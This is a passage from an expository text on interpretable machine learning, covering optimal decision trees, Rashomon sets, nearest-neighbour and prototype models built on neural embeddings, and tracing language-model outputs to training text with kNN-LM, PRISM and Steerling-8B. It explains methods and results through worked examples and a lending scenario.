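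They then ran both comparisons on 109 datasets with two labels each. Under the same depth limit, optimal trees were more accurate than CART's on new data by an average of 1.3 points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5. With no limit, CART was marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were five times as large. A lender therefore has little reason to run an optimal search unless it needs a tree that fits on a page. In that case the search adds a point or two of accuracy, though Babbar and colleagues cite earlier work that found gaps of up to 10 points on some datasets.

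More data does not close the gap between CART and an optimal tree. On artificial data generated by a tree of depth 3, CART with the same depth limit stayed at 98% accuracy however many examples it had, because it kept making the same greedy choices. Without the limit, it reached 100% but needed 11 leaves, while the true tree had eight. When both were trained on 10,000 examples from a real electricity dataset, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than 100.

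Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees overfitted less than greedy ones when they tuned the size of the tree, even on data with many wrong labels. Without tuning, the optimal trees fitted accidents of the training data on small datasets, which is a common worry about searching thoroughly for a tree.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is less favourable to optimal trees. On its 79 classification datasets, GOSDT's trees were much smaller than ordinary ones but scored slightly lower and took about 100 times as long to train. The two studies are compatible because this one compared trees of different sizes. It also measured F1, a score that depends on how well a model finds the positive cases, whereas GOSDT minimises misclassifications. The extra training time hardly matters for a model that a lender trains once a year, but it matters more if the lender wants to regrow the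 tree on many resamples to see which tests reappear.

### How well optimal trees generalise

Recent theory explains why a small optimal tree should do nearly as well on new cases as the best tree of its size. Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, study the tree with at most *L* leaves that has the lowest error on *n* training examples with *d* features. For predicting a number, they compare its squared error on new cases with that of a perfect model, which would know the true average outcome for every input. Call the difference the excess error. If *E*_L is the smallest excess error that any tree with *L* leaves could have, then with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵘ,

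$$\sqrt{\text{excess error}}\;\le\;\sqrt{E_L}+C\sqrt{\frac{L\log(nd)+u}{n}},$$

where *C* depends on the noise and the range of the outcomes.

The first term on the right is the accuracy lost by using a small tree, which more leaves can reduce but more data cannot. The second term is the accuracy lost by having to choose the tree from limited data. Its form comes from counting the candidate trees. Each split has at most *nd* combinations of feature and threshold, so there are at most (*nd*)ᴸ ways to divide the data into *L* leaves, and the logarithm of that number is *L* log(*nd*). Doubling the number of leaves doubles this logarithm, while going from 10 features to 1,000, with 10,000 examples, raises it by only 40%.

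For yes-or-no labels, the part of the excess error rate due to limited data shrinks faster when few cases have nearly even odds of either label. In the worst case, it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

These results need no assumptions about the tree's depth or leaf size, but they apply only to exactly optimal trees. Since the value of *C* is unknown, a lender also cannot use them to calculate how accurate a particular tree will be. Most importantly, they don't show whether *E*_L is small, which determines whether a readable tree can compete with a black box.

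### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin earlier claimed that interpretability need not reduce accuracy on tables of meaningful features. Rudin and colleagues extend this claim to single trees, writing that a fully optimised tree can match forests and neural networks on many problems. However, Vidal and Ferry (2026) write in their survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, that single trees, whether greedy or optimal, are "rarely competitive for complex prediction tasks" and that forests and boosted trees remain the main choice where accuracy matters most.

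Part of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretable. Rudin and colleagues count many kinds of model besides trees, and they concede that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, especially for extremely small models. So someone can believe that a good interpretable model usually exists and still expect a tree with eight leaves to lose accuracy.

The results in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* fit this reading. Its most accurate method overall was the explainable boosting machine, which uses boosting to learn a curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, then adds up their values. People can inspect the curves, but a prediction can't be explained by a short path or a list of examples. On the classification datasets, the method was only slightly more accurate than single trees and *k*-NN. On 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, it was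 clearly more accurate than both, and *k*-NN did especially badly when there were many features. A tree with few leaves can output only a few different numbers, which probably explains part of its disadvantage on these datasets.

Accuracy depends as much on the type of problem as on the type of model. Breiman's forests improved on single trees far more at recognising letters than at predicting diabetes, and an average over many datasets would hide that difference.

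Van der Linden and colleagues compared trees only with other trees, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested only interpretable models. Neither measured the gap to some of the strongest competitors, including ordinary boosted trees, neural networks and tabular foundation models (networks trained in advance on many tables and then applied to new ones). Rudin and colleagues claimed in 2021 that no accuracy is lost on tabular data, but that was before the newest of these models appeared. Vidal and Ferry claim the opposite but give no figures.

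The safest course for a lender is to measure how much accuracy the small tree loses. It can train a strong black box on the same data, test both models on the same held-back cases, and see how many more bad loans or wrongful refusals the tree would cause. If the gap is large, the comparison may also show where the tree is failing, and a better feature may fix that. If the gap is negligible, accuracy is no reason to choose the black box.

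### Many equally good trees

Breiman gave the name Rashomon effect to the fact that many different models can predict about equally well. It refers to a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For trees, the Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is within a tolerance ε of the best:

$$\{\,T:\;R(T)\le R(T^{*})+\varepsilon\,\},$$

where *T*\* is the optimal tree.

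These sets can be large even when the trees must be small. Babbar and colleagues used a variant of SPLIT to look for trees of depth 5 or less whose scores, including a penalty of 0.02 per leaf, were within 0.01 of the best. They confirmed 27 such trees for the COMPAS data, 370 for the bicycle rentals and 850 for a dataset of spam emails. The true numbers may be higher, since the method does not find every tree.

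Rudin's theory that a simple accurate model often exists relies on this effect, but the counts from Babbar and colleagues are not direct evidence for that theory. They include only trees that perform almost as well as the best small tree, which may itself be much less accurate than a black box.

The same effect weakens any single explanation. If the lender allows only one test, the best tree for the eight borrowers tests whether debt is at most 25,000, and it gets one borrower wrong. Thresholds of 15,000, 35,000 and 46,000 each get two wrong, but a difference of one error means almost nothing on so little data. The applicant owes 28,000. The trees with thresholds of 15,000 and 25,000 would refuse the loan because the debt is too high, and the other two would grant it because the debt is low enough. None of the four explanations gives a reason to use its tree instead of another. Vidal and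 Ferry cite research showing that equally accurate models can disagree on many individual cases, which makes some decisions look arbitrary.

A lender can use the Rashomon set to find out which decisions are arbitrary in this sense. If nearly all the near-optimal trees result in refusal for an applicant, the decision does not depend on which tree the lender chose. If the trees are evenly divided, a person should probably review the case. Counting how often each feature appears across the set also gives a better idea of its importance than one tree can. Babbar and colleagues computed importance this way for ten resampled versions of the rental data. This took 14,330 seconds with the full sets and 194 seconds with their approximation, and the results were almost perfectly correlated.

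The lender also has to choose one tree from the set. Rudin and colleagues recommend showing several good models to experts in the field, who may reject a tree because one of its tests makes no sense or relies on a fact that is often recorded wrongly. Having several good trees would also let a lender pick the one whose reasons sound best to customers or regulators. To guard against this, the lender could record how it chose the tree and how many other trees did about as well.

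## Running nearest neighbours and trees on a neural network's features

Nearest neighbours and small trees work best on tables of meaningful features such as income and debt. For photographs and text, a neural network can supply better features than the pixels or words. The network turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training adjusts the network until inputs with the same label tend to have similar embeddings. A *k*-NN model or a decision tree can then predict from the embeddings, and the training examples whose labels decided the prediction can still serve as the explanation.

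### The procedure

A neural network works in layers. Each layer calculates new numbers from those of the layer before it, and the last layer turns them into a score for each label. A developer can hand the final decision to a simple model as follows:

1. Train the network on the task, or take one that somebody else has trained.
2. Choose a layer, usually the one just before the output.
3. Run every training example through the network and store its numbers from that layer as its embedding.
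4. Fit a *k*-NN model or a decision tree to the embeddings and their labels.
5. Run the new case through the network up to the same layer, and let the simple model predict from its embedding.
6. Show the training examples that voted in their original form, as photographs or sentences, because nobody can read the embeddings.

If *h*(*x*) is the embedding of an input *x* and *c* is the rest of the network, the original prediction is *c*(*h*(*x*)). The procedure keeps *h* but replaces *c* with a simple model *g*, so the new prediction is *g*(*h*(*x*)).

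To compare embeddings, developers often use cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, it is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which depends on their direction but not their length. The embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the highest possible similarity, 1, although the straight-line distance between them is 5.

The explanation is faithful only if the simple model makes the prediction, as in step 5. Neighbours shown beside the network's own prediction are post-hoc and may contradict that prediction. To measure how often this would happen, Yadav and Chaudhuri took 1,000 test images from each of two datasets and compared the network's label for each image with the label of the nearest training image in the last layer. The labels matched for 99.8% of the handwritten digits but only 88.1% of the small colour photographs.

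### From one layer to every layer

In 1999, Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed using the activations inside a small network as features for a single nearest neighbour or a decision tree. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) extended the neighbour search to every layer of a deeper network.

Their method finds the 75 nearest training examples in each layer. For every possible label *j*, it then counts how many of these neighbours have a different label:

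$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\text{layers}}\text{number of neighbours whose label is not } j.$$

A low count means that the training data supports the label throughout the network's calculation. To judge whether a count is low, the method computes the same count for several hundred calibration examples, which have known labels and were not used in training. A label's support is the share of calibration examples with a count at least as high as the new case's. The method predicts the label with the most support, and Papernot and McDaniel call that support the prediction's credibility.

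Suppose the method uses four layers and finds 300 neighbours for a photograph, 30 of which show something other than a panda. If 600 of the 750 calibration examples have at least 30 neighbours from a class other than their own, the credibility of "panda" is 600/750, or 0.8.

On handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, the method's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the network's. Credibility was also better than the network's own probabilities at warning that an input was unlike the training data. When Papernot and McDaniel gave images of letters to a network trained only on digits, the network's probability for its chosen digit averaged 33%, while the credibility averaged 6%. However, 300 neighbours are too many for a person to look through, so in practice the explanation has to leave most of them out.

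Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to investigate a known mistake. A popular image-recognition network had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and earlier research had linked the error to a bias about skin colour. The ten nearest basketball images in the network's last hidden layer showed seven black players and three white ones, and the basketballs looked similar to the football. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours became white tennis players on grass. They conclude that the ball contributed to the mistake, perhaps along with skin colour.

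The cropping is better evidence for this than the neighbours are. The search covered only images with the predicted label, so every neighbour had to be a basketball image. Those images resembled the photograph in several ways, including the players' clothes and the position of their arms, and a list of neighbours cannot show which resemblance mattered.

### Choosing a layer

The choice of layer affects both the prediction and the explanation. In Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment, the nearest neighbour's label matched the network's for 32.8% of the colour photographs in the first layer and 88.1% in the last. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) examined the neighbours themselves, running *k*-NN separately on each of the 20 convolutional layers of ResNet18, a standard image network.

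For a photograph of a blue car, the neighbours in the first few layers had similar colours and textures but often weren't cars. In the middle layers, they were mostly cars with a similar front, including the bonnet and headlights. In the deepest layers, most were still cars, but some looked quite unlike the blue car. A deep layer groups images by label, which helps the vote but makes the examples less useful for comparison.

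On the colour photographs, *k*-NN was about as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19 but much less accurate at layer 15. The choice of layer mattered far more than the number of neighbours. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the middle layers gave the most accurate predictions, slightly better than the network's own. Dong and colleagues compared the layers on the test images, so the best layer may be somewhat less accurate on new images. A developer should choose the layer using examples separate from the test set and state the choice with the explanation.

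### Wrapper boxes

Su and colleagues use the term "wrapper box" for a simple model that predicts from a network's embeddings. They tested *k*-NN, decision trees and *L*-means. *L*-means sorts the training examples into as many clusters as there are labels, then gives a new case the majority label of the cluster with the nearest centre. The embeddings came from BART-large, DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large, three language models already trained on the task. For each text, Su and colleagues averaged the embeddings of its words.

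The two text tasks are the ones from the flip-set tests described earlier. ToxiGen has 9,900 statements that people labelled as toxic or benign. e-SNLI has 569,033 pairs of sentences, in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the accuracy of each network and the change, in percentage points, when a wrapper box made the predictions instead.

| | BART-large | DeBERTa-large | Flan-T5-large |
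|---|---|---|---|
| **ToxiGen**, network alone | 80.85% | 82.77% | 81.38% |
| *k*-NN | +0.74 | +0.96 | 0.00 |
| Decision tree | +0.32 | −0.22 | −0.10 |
| *L*-means | −0.96 | −0.53 | −0.21 |
| **e-SNLI**, network alone | 90.28% | 91.75% | 90.85% |
| *k*-NN | +0.11 | −0.77 | −0.62 |
| Decision tree | −0.92 | +0.18 | +0.01 |
| *L*-means | −2.82 | −0.84 | −0.12 |

Most of these differences are too small to be statistically significant. But only about a quarter of the ToxiGen statements are toxic, so a model can miss many of them and still be right most of the time. With DeBERTa's embeddings, the share of toxic statements that the model caught fell from 73.9% for the network to 68.3% for *k*-NN and 62.1% for the decision tree. Both wrapper boxes also raised fewer false alarms, which kept their overall accuracy close to the network's. A website that moderated comments with the tree instead of the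 network would let through noticeably more abuse.

Su and colleagues also tried embeddings from four larger language models, including Llama 3-8B, that had no training on either task. The wrapper boxes were much more accurate than the language models when those models were asked directly. The comparison gives the wrapper boxes an advantage, because they learned from thousands of labelled examples while the language models answered without any.

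Su and colleagues used DeBERTa's embeddings to find flip sets (training examples whose removal changes a prediction) for *k*-NN and decision trees. They also used these embeddings to search for flip sets for *L*-means and to run an earlier method on logistic regression, a linear model similar to the last layer of a network.

| Model | ToxiGen: inputs with a working flip set | ToxiGen: median size | e-SNLI: inputs with a working flip set | e-SNLI: median size |
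|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-NN | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| Decision tree | 12.0% | 24 | 3.2% | 89 |
| *L*-means | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |
| Logistic regression | 27.1% | 51 | 0.4% | 76,446.5 |

The search for *L*-means succeeded on every input, as it did for *k*-NN, but the flip sets were far larger. On e-SNLI, the method for logistic regression returned a set for 89.8% of the inputs, but removing the set almost never changed the prediction. The method was designed for two labels and e-SNLI has three, which Su and colleagues suspect is why it failed.

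### Making the path readable again

When a decision tree runs on embeddings, people can still read the training examples in the leaf, but they can't interpret the tests on the path. A test might be whether the 417th number of the embedding is at most 0.03. Su and colleagues therefore explain their trees by the leaf alone.

*Expanding Data-Agnostic Pivotal Instances Selection Models with Proximity Trees and Ensemble Learning* (Cascione, Setzu and colleagues, 2026) restores the path by changing the tests. Its model, PivotTree, selects a few training examples as pivots and tests how similar the new case is to them. In an example with iris flowers, the tree first checks whether a flower's similarity to one pivot exceeds 0.89, and if so predicts versicolor. Otherwise it checks whether the similarity to a second pivot exceeds 0.85, which decides between virginica and setosa. Another version tests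 only which of two pivots the new case is closer to, so the reader does not have to interpret a threshold.

For images and text, PivotTree measures similarity on the embeddings of a pretrained network. Cascione and colleagues report that it competed well with other interpretable models on 45 datasets while using few pivots. A reader can look at each pivot on the path and see which way the case went. But the reader still has to understand what counts as similar, which Cascione and colleagues name as a key challenge.

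### How many examples carry the weight

The same procedure works with tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables. One such model, TabICL, reads a new table, produces an embedding for each row and passes the embeddings to a small neural network that makes the predictions. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces that small network with a weighted average of the training labels and calls the result KernelICL.

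They distinguish four levels of interpretability, each of which adds a constraint to the one before:

| Level | Constraint on the prediction |
|---|---|
| 0, opaque | None: any function of the input and the training data |
| 1, mechanistic | It must be a weighted average of the training labels |
| 2, geometric | The new case and the training examples must also get their embeddings from the same function, so that the weights measure similarity within one space |
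| 3, distance-based | The weights must also depend only on the Euclidean distance between embeddings, with closer examples never getting less weight |

TabICL does not meet the geometric constraint by itself, because it processes labelled training rows differently from unlabelled new ones. Two identical borrowers could therefore get different embeddings. KernelICL solves this by running the training rows through the network a second time as if they were new. The second pass added 9% to 16% to the run time on the benchmark, and computing the embeddings can take twice as long for very large tables. It also made the *k*-NN version slightly more accurate.

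A weighted average may still be impossible to read if it spreads the weight over thousands of rows. Miftachov and colleagues measure this by the perplexity of the weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ:

$$\text{perplexity}(w)=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\ln w_i\Bigr).$$

We can read the result as an effective number of examples. Five equally weighted examples have a perplexity of 5. If three examples have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.83, slightly below 3 because one of them counts for more. Relative perplexity is the perplexity divided by the number of training rows.

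Miftachov and colleagues tested KernelICL on 55 datasets with two labels each. Its Gaussian version gives every row some weight, which falls off smoothly with distance.

| Model | Accuracy | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, average of 32 runs | 83.33% | – |
| TabICL, single run | 83.05% | – |
| KernelICL, Gaussian weights | 82.87% | 28.63% |
| KernelICL, *k*-NN with *k* chosen for each dataset | 82.79% | 11.89% |
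| KernelICL, *k*-NN with *k* = 5 | 81.28% | 0.28% |

The *k*-NN version with a tuned *k* scores only about half a point below the best TabICL result, and the difference was not statistically significant. But its relative perplexity of 11.89% means that, on a table of 10,000 rows, each prediction uses about 1,200 examples. Using only five examples makes the explanation short enough to read, but lowers accuracy by another 1.5 points. A lender therefore has to choose between the setting that makes KernelICL competitive on accuracy and the one that gives a usefully short explanation, or pick a *k* in between.

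With a similar number of votes, KernelICL was about 5 points more accurate than *k*-NN on the original features. To find out why, Miftachov and colleagues examined a well-known diabetes dataset. With *k* = 5, KernelICL classified 75.3% of the 154 test patients correctly and ordinary *k*-NN 68.8%, a difference of ten patients. KernelICL's neighbours were much closer to the patient than *k*-NN's in blood glucose and body mass index, two major risk factors for diabetes, but less close in insulin and skin thickness. Comparing neighbours this way gives some idea of which features matter most in the embedding, at least when the original features have names.

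### Training the network and the vote together

A network trained to make its own predictions may not produce the best embeddings for a *k*-NN model, so Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025) train the two together in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*. Their model, NN-kNN, gives each stored example its own radius instead of using a fixed number of neighbours. An example contributes to the prediction when the new case falls within its radius, so an input far from every example activates almost none of them. Training adjusts the radius, the weight of the example's vote and the weight of each feature in the distance.

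The table compares the accuracy of several combinations on two image datasets, the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN. "Frozen" features come from a network that finished training before the other model was added.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Small image network alone | 68.9% | 87.5% |
| *k*-NN on the pixels | 33.9% | 46.9% |
| *k*-NN on the network's frozen features | 64.7% | 86.9% |
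| NN-kNN on the network's frozen features | 58.5% | 75.0% |
| NN-kNN trained together with the features | 68.8% | 86.7% |

The network's features almost doubled the accuracy of *k*-NN on both datasets. Joint training then closed the remaining gap with the network on the photographs but did not improve accuracy on the house numbers, where *k*-NN on the network's features was already nearly as accurate as the network. On film reviews, all the combinations were within a few points of each other. The network was small, so it is unclear from these figures whether joint training would help a state-of-the-art model. Ye and colleagues stopped training each model when its accuracy on the test data levelled off, which probably makes all the figures slightly too high.

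To save memory, NN-kNN compares each input with a sample of the stored examples (500 in the results above), so two runs could give the same input different neighbours.

Some of the published explanations are hard to follow. For the review "I loved looking at this movie", NN-kNN correctly predicted "positive". The most active example was "I loved this film", labelled "very positive", and the second most active was an unrelated negative remark. Neither had the predicted label, so the decisive votes must have come from less active examples. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some explanations are less obvious than others and leave a formal evaluation to future work.

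### Prototype networks

A whole photograph may be too much to compare, especially when the answer depends on a detail such as the colour of a bird's throat. Prototype networks compare parts of images instead. The best-known is ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to develop and which first appeared in 2019. It classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. The network divides the photograph into a grid and produces an embedding for each patch.
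2. It measures the distance from every patch to each of its prototypes, which are embeddings that it learned during training. Each prototype belongs to one label.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score and keeps the highest score for each prototype.
4. It multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds the results to get points for each label.
5. It predicts the label with the most points.

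At the end of training, the developers replace each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of the same label. They can then explain a prediction by showing that part of the bird looks like part of a known bird in a real photograph. In one example, one prototype for the lazuli bunting had a score of 4.17 and a weight of 1.28, so it contributed 5.34 points. The lazuli bunting received 36.16 points in total, compared with 21.86 for the indigo bunting.

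Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, give the similarity score as

$$s(z,p)=\ln\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert+\varepsilon},$$

where *z* is the embedding of a patch, *p* is a prototype and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The score rises steeply at very short distances. It is about 0.7 at a distance of 1 and reaches 4, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe as very high, at a distance of about 0.02.

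ProtoPNet uses ten prototypes per label, so a model for 200 bird species has 2,000, and all of them enter into every prediction. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, reduce this number by arranging prototypes in a decision tree. At each node of their ProtoTree, the model finds the patch closest to the node's prototype and calculates

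$$P(\text{prototype present})=e^{-\text{distance}}.$$

During training, the image goes down both branches, weighted by these probabilities, and every leaf contributes to the prediction. Afterwards, the developer can switch to a single path by taking the "present" branch whenever the probability is above ½, which happens when the distance is below about 0.69. This gave the same prediction as the full calculation for 98.7% of the bird test images. Following the path to the most probable leaf instead raised the agreement to 99.9%.

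ProtoTree's tree for 200 bird species had about 200 prototypes, and an average path had 8.3 tests. It classified 82.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet. Part of that advantage may come from the underlying network, since ProtoTree used a larger one, pretrained on photographs of plants and animals. The best black box in the comparison reached 87.5%. The gap was wider on 196 types of car, where the tree reached 86.6% and the best black box 93.8%. Combining five trees raised accuracy to 87.2% for birds and 91.5% for cars, but a reader then has to follow up to 45 tests for a bird.

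The prototypes can reveal that a model has learned the wrong thing. One tree distinguished a grey catbird from a black tern by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water around them. Nauta and colleagues also found prototypes that were harder to interpret, particularly near the top of the tree. They acknowledge that it is not always clear why the model scores an image as highly similar to a prototype.

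### When "similar" parts do not look similar

For ProtoPNet's explanations to make sense, the model should rate two image patches as similar exactly when they look similar to people. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on three ProtoPNets trained to recognise birds. They found patches that looked alike to people but were rated as different, and patches that looked different but were rated as similar.

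In the first experiment, they took a photograph that the model classified correctly and a prototype that it had matched to a sensible place, such as a bird's head. They then searched for small pixel changes that would raise the prototype's score somewhere else in the image. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. After the changes, the model still named the right species but matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before.

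Someone has to construct such changes on purpose, so they may be rare in ordinary use. The second experiment involves a more realistic problem. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if a dataset came from several sources, and trained new models. They then compared each model's scores for a compressed test photograph and for the original, which look almost the same to a person. In the examples they show, the score of the most important prototype dropped sharply for the original, and overall accuracy fell too.

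The models had evidently learned to use traces of the compression as a clue to the species. The explanation showed only two patches of birds side by side, so a reader would naturally assume that they matched because of feathers or shape. The explanation was faithful in that it showed the exact patches and scores the model used, but it was misleading about the reason for the prediction.

People can easily spot the mistake when a model matches a head to a stomach. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, where even an expert may not know which patterns should count as similar. Training on altered images made the models more robust but less accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only ProtoPNet and do not reject prototypes in general, but any model that measures similarity between embeddings could have the same weakness.

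### The embedding remains a black box

All these methods explain *g*, the final vote or path, but not *h*, the embedding. Su and colleagues state that their explanations are faithful to the wrapper box, not to the original network.

Distances between opaque embeddings are harder to explain than distances that depend on an unusual choice of units. A lender can state its units in one sentence, but a distance between embeddings depends on all the network's calculations up to the chosen layer. An applicant who asks why borrower 3 counts as similar to them can learn only that the network gave the two of them similar numbers.

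The embedding may also largely determine the prediction before the neighbours vote. *L*-means predicts from two or three cluster centres, yet in five of the six comparisons its accuracy was within one point of the network's. This is only possible if the network has already grouped the examples largely by label, in which case the vote mostly reflects that grouping. The neighbours then show which group the network put the case in, but don't explain why.

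Training examples can also influence a prediction without voting on it, because the embedding may depend on them. In KernelICL, the labels of all the training rows help determine the embedding of each new row, so a borrower with a weight of zero could still affect the result. A lender who deletes one customer's file from such a model would have to recompute the embeddings to find out whether any predictions change.

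To find out what the embedding responds to, a developer has to change the input and see whether the neighbours change. Papernot and McDaniel did this by cropping out the football, and Hoffmann and colleagues did it by removing the compression. If the data is a table with meaningful features, running *k*-NN on the original features first is also worthwhile. If that is nearly as accurate, the lender can explain why the neighbours count as close as well as how they voted.

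## Tracing a language model's output to training text

The classifiers in the previous section, including those built on a language model's embeddings, give each input a single label. When a language model writes text, people want to know where a sentence came from. Some systems look up stored training text while computing the output, and others search for similar text afterwards.

### One prediction for every token

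A language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Each pick is a classification with one label for every token in the vocabulary, often around 100,000 labels. Explaining a 300-token answer with even five neighbours per token would give the reader 1,500 examples.

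The training set is also much larger. Each position in the training text is an example, with the preceding tokens as its features and the next token as its label. A language model may learn from more than a trillion tokens, which is well over a million times as many examples as in the larger dataset that Su and colleagues used. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that many outputs come from patterns spread over billions of tokens rather than from one memorised passage. Those outputs may have no short list of sources.

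For any system that shows training text beside an output, we can test whether it uses that text to compute the output by deleting the text from the system's storage, leaving the trained network unchanged, and computing the output again. If the token probabilities can change, the system uses the text; otherwise, the text is only similar to the output.

### The nearest-neighbour language model

The nearest-neighbour language model (*k*NN-LM) does consult text. To build one, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added a store of examples to a network that had already finished training. The model works in four steps:

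1. Run the training text through the network once. At each position, store the embedding of the preceding text and the token that came next.
2. To predict a new token, compute the embedding of the text so far and find the *k* closest embeddings in the store. Khandelwal and colleagues used *k* = 1,024.
3. Let each neighbour vote for the token that followed it, with more weight for closer neighbours.
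4. Mix the result of the vote with the network's own prediction.

If neighbour *i* is at squared distance *d*ᵢ and its next token is *w*ᵢ, the probability of token *y* is

$$p(y)=\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i:\,w_i=y}e^{-d_i}}{\sum_{i}e^{-d_i}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{network}}(y),$$

where λ is the neighbours' share of the prediction. On the main test, a share of 0.25 worked best.

Suppose the text so far is "Dickens wrote" and the vote uses only three neighbours. Their squared distances are 1, 2 and 3, and their next tokens are "Oliver", "Great" and "Oliver". The vote gives "Oliver" 0.76 and "Great" 0.24. If the network gives them 0.20 and 0.40, the final probabilities are 0.34 for "Oliver" and 0.36 for "Great", so "Great" ranks higher even though "Oliver" won the vote. If we delete the "Great" entry without replacing it, "Great" falls to 0.30 and "Oliver" rises to 0.40. The deleted text passes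 the test because removing it changes the output.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 16 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The first two rows below use a standard Wikipedia dataset, and the other three use a different selection of Wikipedia text.

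| Text used to train the network | Text in the store | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 103 million tokens | none | 18.65 |
| 103 million tokens | the same text | 16.12 |
| 100 million tokens | none | 19.59 |
| 2.87 billion tokens | none | 15.17 |
| 100 million tokens | 2.87 billion tokens | 13.73 |

The most surprising result is in the last row. A network trained on 100 million tokens, with the rest of the text available in the store, predicted better than a network trained on all the text. The best share to give the neighbours also rose as the store grew, so a larger store can account for more of each prediction.

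Using only as many neighbours as a person could read would lose part of the gain. Accuracy kept improving as the model used more neighbours, up to the full 1,024, though eight were enough to beat the best earlier result. These tests measured how well the model predicts existing text, not the quality of the text it writes.

### What the store costs and what it explains

The store has one entry per token, so it grows quickly. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2021) estimates that 100 million tokens could need 200 gigabytes. At the same rate, a trillion tokens would need about 2 million gigabytes. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each embedding to 64 bytes for the search, which would reduce the trillion-token store to 64,000 gigabytes. The predictions got slightly worse when they also used the compressed embeddings to weight the votes.

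Building the store of 103 million entries took about two hours on one processor. The model must then search the store for every token it predicts. Processing 250,000 tokens of test text took about 25 minutes, or 6 milliseconds per token.

The explanation covers only the neighbours' part of the formula. In the Dickens example, the neighbours supplied 0.06 of the 0.36 for "Great", or about 17%, and the network supplied the rest without retrieving any text. A display should print that percentage beside the passages to avoid overstating their influence. If a publisher asks a developer to remove a novel, deleting its entries from the store immediately stops them from affecting predictions, but the network may still reproduce the novel because it learned from the same text.

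*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) helps to explain what the neighbours add. An ordinary language model scores a token by comparing the embedding of the text so far with one learned embedding for that token. The store can serve the same purpose, with many embeddings per token instead of one. Both halves of the *k*NN-LM therefore compare embeddings, but only those in the store come from particular passages.

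Khandelwal and colleagues found that the store helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts. In these cases, the explanation may rest on very little text. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) notes that a token has one entry in the store for each time it occurs in the text. A surname that occurs five times can therefore get at most five of the 1,024 votes, so predicting it depends on the network placing those passages very close to the new one.

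### Prototypes instead of passages

PRISM, a model by Ley and colleagues, replaces the huge store with a small set of learned prototypes, like those of the image model ProtoPNet. In experiments on simple children's stories, the standard model had 1,024 prototypes and used at most 16 per token. Each active prototype adds a fixed pattern of token scores, multiplied by its similarity to the current embedding. A residual term adds whatever the prototypes miss.

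In one test, the model had to predict the word after "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little". A prototype for common phrases mainly raised the score of "bit", while another raised "love", "care" and "effort". The display also shows training passages that activate each prototype.

The passages fail the deletion test, although the prototypes pass it. Training pulls each prototype towards real examples, but Ley and colleagues deliberately omit ProtoPNet's final step, which replaces each prototype with an actual training example. The passages are therefore neighbours of the prototypes the model used. In *PRISM*, Ley and Adebayo (2025) presented the models as showing which training samples a prediction relies on, which is more than the design supports.

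PRISM models with up to 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were on average as accurate as ordinary models of the same size, or within 2.5 percentage points of them. Removing the residual from the standard children's-story model nearly doubled its perplexity, though removing the prototypes did far more damage.

### Steerling-8B's concept layer

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs described in August 2026, applies the same additive idea to concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept" for anything a person would recognise in a text, from Mediterranean cuisine to sarcasm. Software labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The model has 8 billion parameters and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in each block in any order rather than strictly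 from left to right.

Just before the output, a concept layer splits the network's embedding *h* into three parts:

$$h=\hat{k}+\hat{u}+\varepsilon.$$

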